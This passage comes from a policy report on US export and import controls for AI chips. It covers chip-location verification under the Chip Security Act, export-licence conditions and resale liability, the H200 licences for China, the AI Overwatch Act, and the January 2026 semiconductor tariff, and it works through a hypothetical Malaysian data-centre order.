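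The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

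Representative Mike Rogers introduced that bill as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026). The text, released on 8 December, is more than 4,000 pages long. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. That description would fit either the March or the June wording, since companies can track chips through audits and inventories or through built-in features. The House could vote on the bill as early as that week, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

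With a one-year deadline, the requirement would take effect too late for the Malaysian order. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the company received its H200s the following spring, the chips would not need a mechanism at delivery. The requirement would apply to them only if the company moved them abroad or transferred them after the requirement took effect.

BIS could act sooner by writing a requirement into the licence. Senator Cotton, the act's Senate sponsor, asked the Commerce Department in October 2025 to consider something similar for Malaysia (Cotton, 2025). He proposed that officials work with willing companies on software and firmware features, and offer faster customs clearance to shipments with them.

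### Requiring a result or naming a technique

The May 2025 bill named a technique, while the later versions set a result and list several acceptable ways of achieving it. The June amendment gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic written statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
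- timed replies to a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

The bill calls the written statements "attestations", but they come from a company and have nothing to do with a chip's cryptographic attestation.

This flexibility makes sense where the risk differs. An American cloud company that runs its own building in Norway has staff who can count the chips, so requiring a location system there might add little. The Malaysian company has no American parent, so unless Commerce judged it reliable, it would need audits, timed replies or another approved method. Flexible rules also adapt better to new technology. BIS's old limit on link speed gave Nvidia an exact figure to design around. Similarly, a law that specified one location technique could become outdated, and smugglers could learn to defeat it.

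Companies will tend to choose the cheapest method that the rule allows. Rehman objected that the audits need only be "periodic". If operators know when inspectors are coming, they can prepare, for instance by borrowing chips to replace missing ones. Rehman therefore wanted random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

A rule of this kind needs a result precise enough to test, and "reliable verification" doesn't specify a number. BIS could require, for example, a 95% chance of noticing within 30 days that 1% of a shipment has gone missing, which would be 100 chips in the Malaysian order. An annual audit would fail this test because chips that left the day after an audit could go unnoticed for almost a year. Monthly counts or daily timed replies might pass. BIS could also approve one technique in advance to give smaller companies a ready-made way to comply, and let other companies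 prove that their own methods work equally well.

### Covering exports only or all production

Like the May 2025 bill, the later versions cover only exports and transfers abroad. The June amendment adds that it does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States, to companies such as TSMC that only manufacture other firms' designs, or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

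An export-only rule fits the aim of stopping diversion and spares domestic customers the cost. It also stays close to the powers BIS already has under ECRA. But it would not cover chips that a smuggler buys from a dealer in Texas and ships abroad with false papers, because those chips would never go through the licensed export process.

An export-only rule also does little to verify compliance with rules on how people use chips. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, China would want proof about data centres in Texas as well as those in Malaysia, but an export-only rule would provide none for those in Texas.

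Requiring the features in all production would close these gaps for new chips, but it would likely need a new statute, which domestic buyers would probably oppose. A compromise would require the permanent identity, signed firmware and attestation in every AI chip, and timed replies only for chips that go abroad. This would add little burden at home, since Nvidia's recent chips already have the first three features. If the government later needed location checks at home, it could require a software update without waiting for new hardware.

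### Whether the features are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

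One supporter's recollection of private talks is weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's work on Fleet Intelligence and the identity keys and attestation already in its chips support it. It is reasonable to call a key-erasing package or an expiring licence "infeasible" on a 180-day deadline. The word is much less convincing for timed replies from recent chips, and it hardly applies to audits, which the committee version accepts.

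A better objection is that Nvidia's software is untested against people who want it to fail. Nvidia designed it for cooperative customers, but BIS would rely on it to catch people who might disconnect the chips, interfere with the program that handles the replies or try to extract a key. A trial in Malaysia could test this if BIS paid an independent team to move some chips secretly and try to fake their location. BIS could also measure how often honest owners set off false alarms.

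False alarms could take up much of BIS's time. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. If companies had exported a million chips with timed replies, and one in a thousand stopped replying each month because of ordinary faults, BIS could receive 1,000 reports a month. That is 100 for each new employee, in addition to their work on licences and regulations. The March 2026 version of the bill reduces the problem by giving companies reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before they must report.

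The estimate also puts the cost of the bill's mandates on private companies below $214 million a year, but that figure does not include the cost of the features themselves. It covers only the cost of giving information to Commerce, and only for companies that do not need a licence. The budget office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate, because exporters have no right to a licence.

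### Security holes and shut-off switches

A required feature could also make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could compromise the systems that use American chips, including allies' systems.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against both back doors and kill switches in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged back doors. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave officials a built-in way to decrypt conversations. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could block that access while keeping the encryption, and the project failed.

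A location check requires much less access than Clipper did. The chip signs a random number and returns it, and the inspector learns how long the reply took. The inspector does not need to read the owner's data or send the chip any other command. Customers already rely on the same signing function when they use attestation to protect their own work.

The check still adds some risk. It needs a program that communicates with the outside world and can request the chip's signature, and a bug in that program could let an intruder in. Someone also has to store the results, and a central list of where the world's most valuable chips are would attract thieves and spies. Nvidia could reduce the first risk by publishing the program's source code and having the owner's server start every exchange, so no outsider needs a connection into the data centre. BIS could reduce the second by keeping only the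 answer it needs, such as whether a chip is in Malaysia.

The June amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch (a remote shut-off), a geofence (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or, for location verification, a physical change to the hardware. That should reassure some buyers, but the amendment does not forbid Commerce to require any of these, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers intact.

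Buyers who distrust American chips already have some reason to worry, because a company that signs firmware could issue an update that disables the chip. But for now the owner can decline the update and keep using the chip. With an expiring licence, the chip would slow down or stop unless someone approved a renewal.

The argument for accepting this is that detecting chips does not recover them. If BIS learned that 2,000 H200s were in China, it could punish the seller and refuse further licences, but the chips would keep working. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before each chip could connect.

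A failure of the licensing system could affect every customer at once. An outage could stop legitimate data centres, and anyone who stole the signing key could issue permits for smuggled chips. Foreign governments might also fear that the US government would refuse renewals during an unrelated dispute. Location checks work without a shut-off, so a government can introduce them first and decide on operating licences separately.

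It is uncertain how buyers would react to location checks alone. Some industry groups expect the act to hurt sales abroad. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that a group of companies rejected that claim in a June 2026 letter supporting the act. Supporters argue that better tracking would make it safer to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, and the May 2025 bill offered the prospect of faster approvals and larger shipments in return. A buyer might well accept a location check to get 10,000 H200s several months earlier, but probably not if a comparable chip were available without one. For that case, the June amendment lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, enough foreign chips without such features are on the market, and Commerce's other export powers have not solved the problem. Commerce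 would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis supporting the waiver.

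## Selling only to buyers who accept the terms

The Malaysian company has to accept a location check or an audit only if BIS makes it a condition of the sale, normally through an export licence. The seller and several government departments examine the buyer before the servers leave Taiwan, but after delivery they rely mainly on what the buyer reports.

### From application to renewal

Suppose a Taiwanese server builder is supplying the 10,000 H200s. It applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, and states the chips' classification, their number and value, the companies that will handle them and the address where they will run. Officials can check these facts against one another. Because 10,000 H200s need about 10 megawatts, a site with a 2-megawatt grid connection could not run most of them, and the company would have to explain where the rest were going. But officials can make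 these checks only when a seller applies, so they would miss a dealer who ships the servers as ordinary computers without applying.

The server builder also makes a know-your-customer check, which covers who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that exporters typically collect a company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and only sometimes compare them with a business registry. For high-risk sales, they propose identifying the buyer's ultimate owners and their shareholdings, and screening the buyer against US lists of restricted parties. Identifying the ultimate owners could decide the outcome of the Malaysian order, because BIS presumes that it will refuse a buyer whose ultimate parent is in China, and a basic check might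 stop at a holding company in the British Virgin Islands.

Even the fuller check depends on databases that may not show that a shareholder in Kuala Lumpur is holding shares for someone else. It also covers the buyer only at the time of the check, so Avellar and Grunewald treat it as a screen before export, not as a way to monitor the buyer afterwards. A company with honest owners could pass and still sell some of its chips a year later because it needed money.

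In an end-use statement, the buyer declares what it will do with the chips and promises to avoid prohibited uses, such as weapons development. The seller can compare the declaration with the buyer's business. A small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of AI chips would stand out. A cloud company is harder to judge, because renting out computing power could justify almost any order and the real users are its customers. Avellar and Grunewald rated this comparison low in effectiveness, since a front company can choose a line of business that fits the order. The signed statement still has some value because lying to BIS is an offence in itself, so officials who cannot prove where the chips went may be able to prove that the buyer lied.

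BIS then shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide or to send the case to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. Reviewers can use intelligence that no seller has, and they may notice that five modest applications from different sellers trace back to the same owner. They have much less information to check if the buyer was founded six months ago. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald judged that even the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.

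If officials approve the sale, they write the compliance framework into the licence. The company then has to keep the chips at one address in Johor, admit inspectors and get approval for any resale. It might also have to report the serial number of every chip twice a year, answer location checks, screen its cloud customers and keep records of who they are.

Vague conditions are hard to enforce. If a company must take "reasonable steps" against diversion and 2,000 chips go missing, it can argue about whether its steps were reasonable. A duty to report any chip that has been missing for seven days leaves less room for argument. The licence holder, here the server builder, must also give the conditions in writing to the companies they apply to.

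The shipment produces invoices, packing lists, an air waybill (the carrier's record of air freight) and a warehouse record of what arrived. An auditor who compares these with the licence would notice if the seller shipped 10,000 chips and the warehouse received 9,600. Forged papers could defeat the comparison, and it covers only the journey. Exporters file the details of shipments from the United States in a federal database that BIS can search, but the servers in this order travel from Taiwan to Malaysia, so BIS would not have those details unless the licence required the seller to send them.

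The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the records BIS already holds show cumulative shipments, not current stock. If the Malaysian company sold 2,000 chips, those records would still show 10,000. An honest company would correct the figure in its half-yearly reports, but if it lied, only a check that did not rely on the company's own statements could reveal that the chips were gone.

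A licence usually lasts four years. When it expires, deliveries have to stop, but the chips already in Johor keep working. By then, BIS's main leverage is the company's wish for more chips. A new licence application is a good time to compare past reports with electricity bills and customer records, but BIS has no such leverage over a buyer who planned to order only once. BIS could keep more leverage by releasing the order in four lots of 2,500 chips, each after an inspector had counted the previous lot. A company that diverted the first lot would then lose the other 7,500 chips.

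### Who is liable after a resale

The EAR continue to apply to the chips after the first sale. If the Malaysian company sells 2,000 chips without the approval its licence requires, it breaks US law even though it is foreign. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the sale would be worth $60 million and the maximum penalty would be $120 million. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison, but they must prove that the person broke the law wilfully.

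The companies earlier in the chain have a lighter duty. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that a reseller intends to divert them. The EAR defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

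A seller's duty to inquire begins with a "red flag", a sign that something about the sale is wrong. The buyer might order far more than its business needs, or ask for a configuration unsuited to the country where it says the servers will run. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. It also must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

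These rules punish a seller who ignores a warning, but they do not require it to keep looking for warnings after delivery. A seller that hears nothing from its customer for two years may not know about a diversion or be liable for it. If reporting conditions required the server builder to collect the half-yearly inventories, and one listed only 8,000 chips, the builder could no longer claim ignorance when the same customer ordered again.

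The duties become harder to enforce with each new holder. Suppose the Malaysian company sells the 2,000 chips to its neighbour in Kuala Lumpur, which sells 500 to a trader in Thailand, who sells them to a company in Shenzhen. All of them are subject to the EAR. But the Malaysian company has seen the licence conditions and wants more American chips, while the trader may have seen only an invoice and may have no business in the United States. BIS can fine the trader on its own authority, but an arrest would normally require an indictment and extradition. Tracing the chips would require access to company records and perhaps to buildings abroad. Avellar and Grunewald consider this impractical without formal cooperation from the governments concerned.

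In Nvidia's sales network, a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply a wide range of smaller resellers. BIS can supervise the distributors fairly easily, but it is more likely to lose track of chips among the resellers. BIS could reduce that risk by approving a resale only if the new holder signs the original terms, and by keeping the old holder responsible for reporting until the new holder signs.

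### Approving more than one sale at a time

A licence for each sale lets officials fit the terms to the buyer, but it takes a lot of work. The US government has tried or proposed several other methods:

| Method | What officials approve | Main pressure on buyers to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for each sale | A named buyer, place and quantity | Penalties, and the need for future licences |
| Data Center Validated End User programme (2024) | A data-centre operator and its sites | Loss of the status |
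| Country tiers and caps (2025, withdrawn) | A total amount of computing power per country | Better access for companies that met security standards |
| Agreement between governments | A large programme in one country | The wider relationship between the two governments |
| H200 policy for China (2026) | A chip model, its quantity and its Chinese buyer | Penalties, and the need for future licences |

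BIS has run a validated end user programme since 2007, and in October 2024 it opened a version for data centres. An operator applies once, with details of its sites, owners, customers and security, and agrees to let US officials visit. After approval, sellers can supply it without a separate licence for each delivery. The operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which covers the main gap in the ordinary rules. If the Malaysian company bought chips every month, BIS could replace 12 brief reviews a year with one thorough review at the start and two reports a year.

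The operator has a strong reason to protect a status that speeds up all its future purchases. But if BIS mistakenly grants the status to a dishonest operator, that operator could build up a large stock of chips before its first false report is discovered. Honest operators can also lose the status. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw it from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China as a change of policy, not as a punishment for diversion.

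The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the total computing power exported to most countries, in addition to requiring checks on buyers. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept the presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, and put most of the world, including Malaysia, in a middle group. Each country in that group would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Malaysian order would have used a fifth of its country's allowance. Small orders would not have counted towards the total, and companies that met strict security standards could have received separate and much larger allowances. One of these would have let a company based in a middle-group country build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

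A cap limits the damage if officials misjudge individual buyers, because it restricts how much computing power can accumulate in a country. It also penalises buyers for things they cannot control. A Malaysian university, for example, could have been refused because a cloud company had already used up the country's allowance. When the new administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it complained that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier.

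The administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. By the rule of thumb used for the Malaysian site, that could power about 5 million H200s, or 500 times the Malaysian order. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

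An agreement of this kind can oblige the host government to open company records, admit inspectors and have customs officers check for chips leaving the country. This could provide much of the foreign cooperation that BIS needs to trace resales. According to Avellar and Grunewald, G42 is also developing a system to make the use of its computing power more transparent to the members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. But the chips are part of a larger deal in which the UAE also promised to invest in American data centres. If G42 filed a poor report, officials would have to weigh the breach against those investments and the diplomatic relationship. The governments have not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell which breaches would stop deliveries.

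### The H200 licences for China

The most detailed set of terms applies to the riskiest destination. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to ship H200s and similar chips from the United States to China case by case. To qualify for this treatment, the exporter has to certify or provide evidence of the following:

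- American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and the chips will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve those customers.
- The total computing power of the model sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
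- The buyer has described its physical security and know-your-customer procedures, and has listed any intended remote users with links to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory will review every shipment in the United States before export.

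The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample that it selects itself, and it confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. This protects against a stronger chip being shipped as an H200, but it doesn't show what happens to the chips in China.

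The quantity cap depends on US sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. As American buyers move to newer chips, US sales of the H200 will slow, and so will the growth of the cap. BIS can check compliance with the cap largely through Nvidia's own shipping records. The conditions on use are harder to verify. A buyer in Shanghai could copy a model's weights to another company in minutes, and the rule does not require location checks, inventory reports or inspections after delivery. BIS could add these requirements to individual licences.

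BIS expected the policy to produce 100 more applications a year and estimated that the additional paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems too little time for an exporter to document its US supply, its factory capacity, the buyer's security and the buyer's remote users. If the estimate reflects how closely BIS expects to examine the evidence, the certifications may be little more than promises.

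Nvidia's licensed sales to China began slowly. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put these sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or eight times the Malaysian order. The sales made up only 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

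The American terms do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The US government had approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, but the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had probably not counted most of them as sales by October. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips were already in China.

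The episode is therefore a poor test of whether the conditions work. Few of the chips have been running in China for long, and buyers have had little time to break the terms. It does show that a conditional sale needs the consent of both the buyer and the buyer's government. If Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, easier terms from Washington may not increase sales much.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

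The AI Overwatch Act would put some limits on these sales into statute, so BIS could not loosen them by itself. Representative Brian Mast introduced the first version in December 2025. At the time, House Republicans wanted Congress to review chip sales the way it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill.

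The April text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), divides chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need an individual licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, was in China or another country of concern. This group includes everything under 3A090 and 4A090, as well as chips with memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth test would add the H20, which has 4,000 gigabytes a second.

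BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, the strongest chips the act covers. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The H200 falls just below these thresholds, with a TPP of 15,824 and a density of 19.4, while the B200 is well above the first, with a TPP of about 36,000. A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 faces a stricter test and is restricted from a TPP of 4,800, or less if it is dense enough. Nvidia therefore could not avoid the restriction by designing a new chip just under the 21,000 limit, as it did under earlier limits with the A800 and H20.

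BIS would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a licence for any covered chips it could still license. It would also have to certify that there were verifiable and enforceable ways of ensuring that the buyer had not supported a country of concern's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and never would. No official can know that about a large Chinese internet company, especially since Chinese law can require companies to help the security services. An honest official might therefore approve very little, while one who wanted the sale could certify anyway, though members of Congress would have the supporting analysis and could challenge the certification.

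The April text gives Congress notice of a licence but no special power to block it. Congress would have to pass a law to do that, and if the president vetoed the law, two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override the veto. Thirty days is a short time to do this, so the notice requirement would probably lead mainly to publicity and delay.

The text would also cancel existing licences to export covered chips to countries of concern, including those for the 10 approved H200 buyers. BIS would then have to deny all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy. Because the text sets no deadline for the strategy, the department could end this pause within weeks or leave it in place for years.

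The December version may differ on these points. The Business Times reported that this version aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, also described an 18-month ban. The April text had no end date for its ban on restricted chips. If the reports are right, the negotiators accepted a time limit to get the measure into the bill. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 would end in June 2028, by which time Blackwell chips will be well behind the newest ones and the pressure to sell them will be greater.

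The Malaysian order would be largely unaffected as long as the company had no Chinese parent, because Malaysia is not a country of concern. But an American competitor could gain an advantage, because the Malaysian company could still need a licence when the competitor did not, even if both met the same security standards. The April text exempts "trusted United States persons" from the ordinary chip licence requirements when they send chips to data centres they own and control outside embargoed countries. To qualify, they would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%, and pass yearly audits or make yearly attestations.

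### Rewards for accepting checks, and the doubt about refusals

Supporters of such exemptions argue that BIS should spend its limited time on risky buyers. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the act for pairing congressional oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies". CSIS favoured a voluntary version, in which companies that let officials verify how they use chips would get simpler conditions and persistent offenders would face penalties.

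If the Malaysian company could rent out each H200 for $2 an hour, a 90-day delay would cost it about $43 million in revenue, so it would have a strong reason to accept frequent checks in return for quick approval. BIS would get better information than it could easily demand from a reluctant buyer, and other companies would see that cooperating led to quicker approval.

The reward has to depend on checks that are hard for a dishonest buyer to pass. A smuggler would sign an end-use statement or fill in a half-yearly form to get quick approval. BIS could offer modest benefits for paperwork and keep larger approvals for companies whose chips it had counted or located independently. It should also offer the reward to any buyer who passes, because a foreign company has less reason to accept the checks if American ownership matters more than their results.

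Rewards also lose their value if buyers expect approval whatever they do, and officials may not refuse a valuable sale. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The fee on $2.4 billion of sales would be as much as $600 million, which gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change on other grounds, saying in a bureau statement that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

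Nvidia can also influence the rules. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling to China. Lawfare reported that Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The AI Overwatch Act got further a year later, but partly because of unusual circumstances. The Business Times attributed its late support to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to questions about whether the company's leadership had complied with export law.

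A statutory ban is the firmest answer to this doubt, because it takes the decision away from officials who might want the sale. It is also the least flexible, since even a buyer who accepted every check could not get the chips. Where officials can still approve sales, BIS could set the consequences of a breach in advance. The Malaysian licence might state that if the company could not account for 1% of its chips within 30 days, further deliveries would stop until an inspector had counted the rest. BIS could also publish how many applications it refused each quarter and how often it stopped deliveries after a breach. If it approved every large order for several years and never stopped a delivery, buyers would reasonably conclude that they could ignore the terms.

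## Restricting imports and transit

A country's export terms do not apply to chips it imports. Suppose a data centre in Texas orders 10,000 AI chips that a South Korean company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. The delivery needs no US export licence, but the US government can block the import. An import rule could require imported AI chips either to have specified verification features or to go to a registered buyer who has accepted a compliance framework.

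A rule about buyers could start sooner than a rule about features because it works with existing chips, but a rule about features puts pressure on every designer that wants American customers. The US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). Few designers would give up that market to avoid adding a location check.

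Malaysia could adopt the same rule for its own data centres. Its market is smaller, so a designer might ignore a feature that only Malaysia required. But if Malaysia copied an American requirement, the designer would already have a version of the chip that met it.

An import rule covers fewer chips as production moves to the United States. TSMC has made Blackwell dies in Arizona since October 2025. Once American plants can also package them, finished chips could reach Texas without crossing a border, and only a manufacturing requirement would cover those chips.

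### Three American powers

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust" imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. Presidents have mostly used it for tariffs, but President Carter used it in 1979 to stop oil imports from Iran, so it could probably support a licensing system for chips. However, Commerce's December 2025 report on semiconductors concerned American dependence on foreign factories, so a rule restricting chips that lack verification features would be easier to defend in court if Commerce first investigated that problem.

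Commerce's rules on foreign technology in American supply chains, which grew out of a 2019 executive order, also let it block or set conditions on deals in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. Its 2025 rule on internet-connected cars bans certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software and requires importers to file declarations that their vehicles comply. Commerce could write a similar rule for AI chips, but it would cover Huawei and not the South Korean designer.

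The third power belongs to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise many electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. It refuses new authorisations for equipment on its Covered List of security risks, which includes Huawei's telecoms and video surveillance equipment. In July 2026, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended the ban to devices containing "logic-bearing" parts from listed companies. The FCC refuses such a device only when it would also refuse the same device made entirely by the listed company. It would refuse a network switch with a Huawei processor, but would refuse a server with Huawei AI chips only if a complete Huawei server also counted as covered equipment.

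The FCC has recently begun listing whole categories of foreign-made goods, including drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the only exemption for the newer categories is a Conditional Approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. The same structure would suit AI chips, with all foreign-made chips listed and those with the required features then approved. But the statute behind the list concerns communications equipment, and AI chips don't fit that category well.

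| Power | Foreign suppliers it can reach | What it can impose | Use on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 | All | Tariffs, and probably quotas or licences | 25% tariff since January 2026 |
| Commerce's supply-chain rules | Companies linked to designated adversaries | Bans, declarations and other conditions | None |
| FCC Covered List | Listed companies, or all foreign makers of a listed product | Bans with individual approvals | None aimed at AI chips |

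The government has hesitated to exclude parts that its own data centres need. In August, Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the FCC was drafting an import ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data between servers over fibre. Microsoft lobbied against the ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. In September, Kwon (2026) reported in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* that the FCC's final equipment rules had left out transceivers. Chinese companies supplied about two-thirds of the world's transceivers in 2025. The United States depends even more heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips, so an import rule would have to admit nearly all of them from the day it took effect. In practice, the rule would have to start with features the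 chips already have.

### The tariff of January 2026

The 25% tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) defines the covered chips by two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, and the second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The tariff also covers servers and boards containing these chips.

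| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | In a tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The bands closely match two products, and the White House fact sheet named both, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. These products are also the leading chips that BIS's January export policy made eligible for export to China. The more powerful B200, which Nvidia cannot sell in China, enters the United States without this duty.

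Seven exemptions free most of the remaining American buyers from the duty. They cover US data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add others. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the duty as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States.

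The government taxes H200s bound for China when they enter the United States, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging for licence applications. The chips have to pass through an American laboratory to qualify for the favourable licence policy, which makes an import tax possible. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the duty is $7,500. Importers can normally reclaim nearly all of a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules this out, because otherwise the tariff would raise almost nothing from the chips it was designed for.

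The data-centre exemption applies only to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, enough for about 100,000 H200s. If the invented Malaysian company built its 10-megawatt site in Texas instead, the site would not qualify, and the duty on its 10,000 chips would be $75 million unless another exemption applied.

The exemption may not last. The proclamation required Commerce to report on the data-centre market by 1 July 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found that the report was still unpublished in late August. In October the exemption remained under review, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), and the administration was reportedly developing a second, broader tariff that would cover servers. Law360's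 *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt from this second tariff.

CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data centre and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk from 2027 to 2031. Amazon and Google would pay much of that tax, so the investment figure is best read as a lobbying estimate, but the tariff would very likely reduce investment.

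### A charge is not a condition

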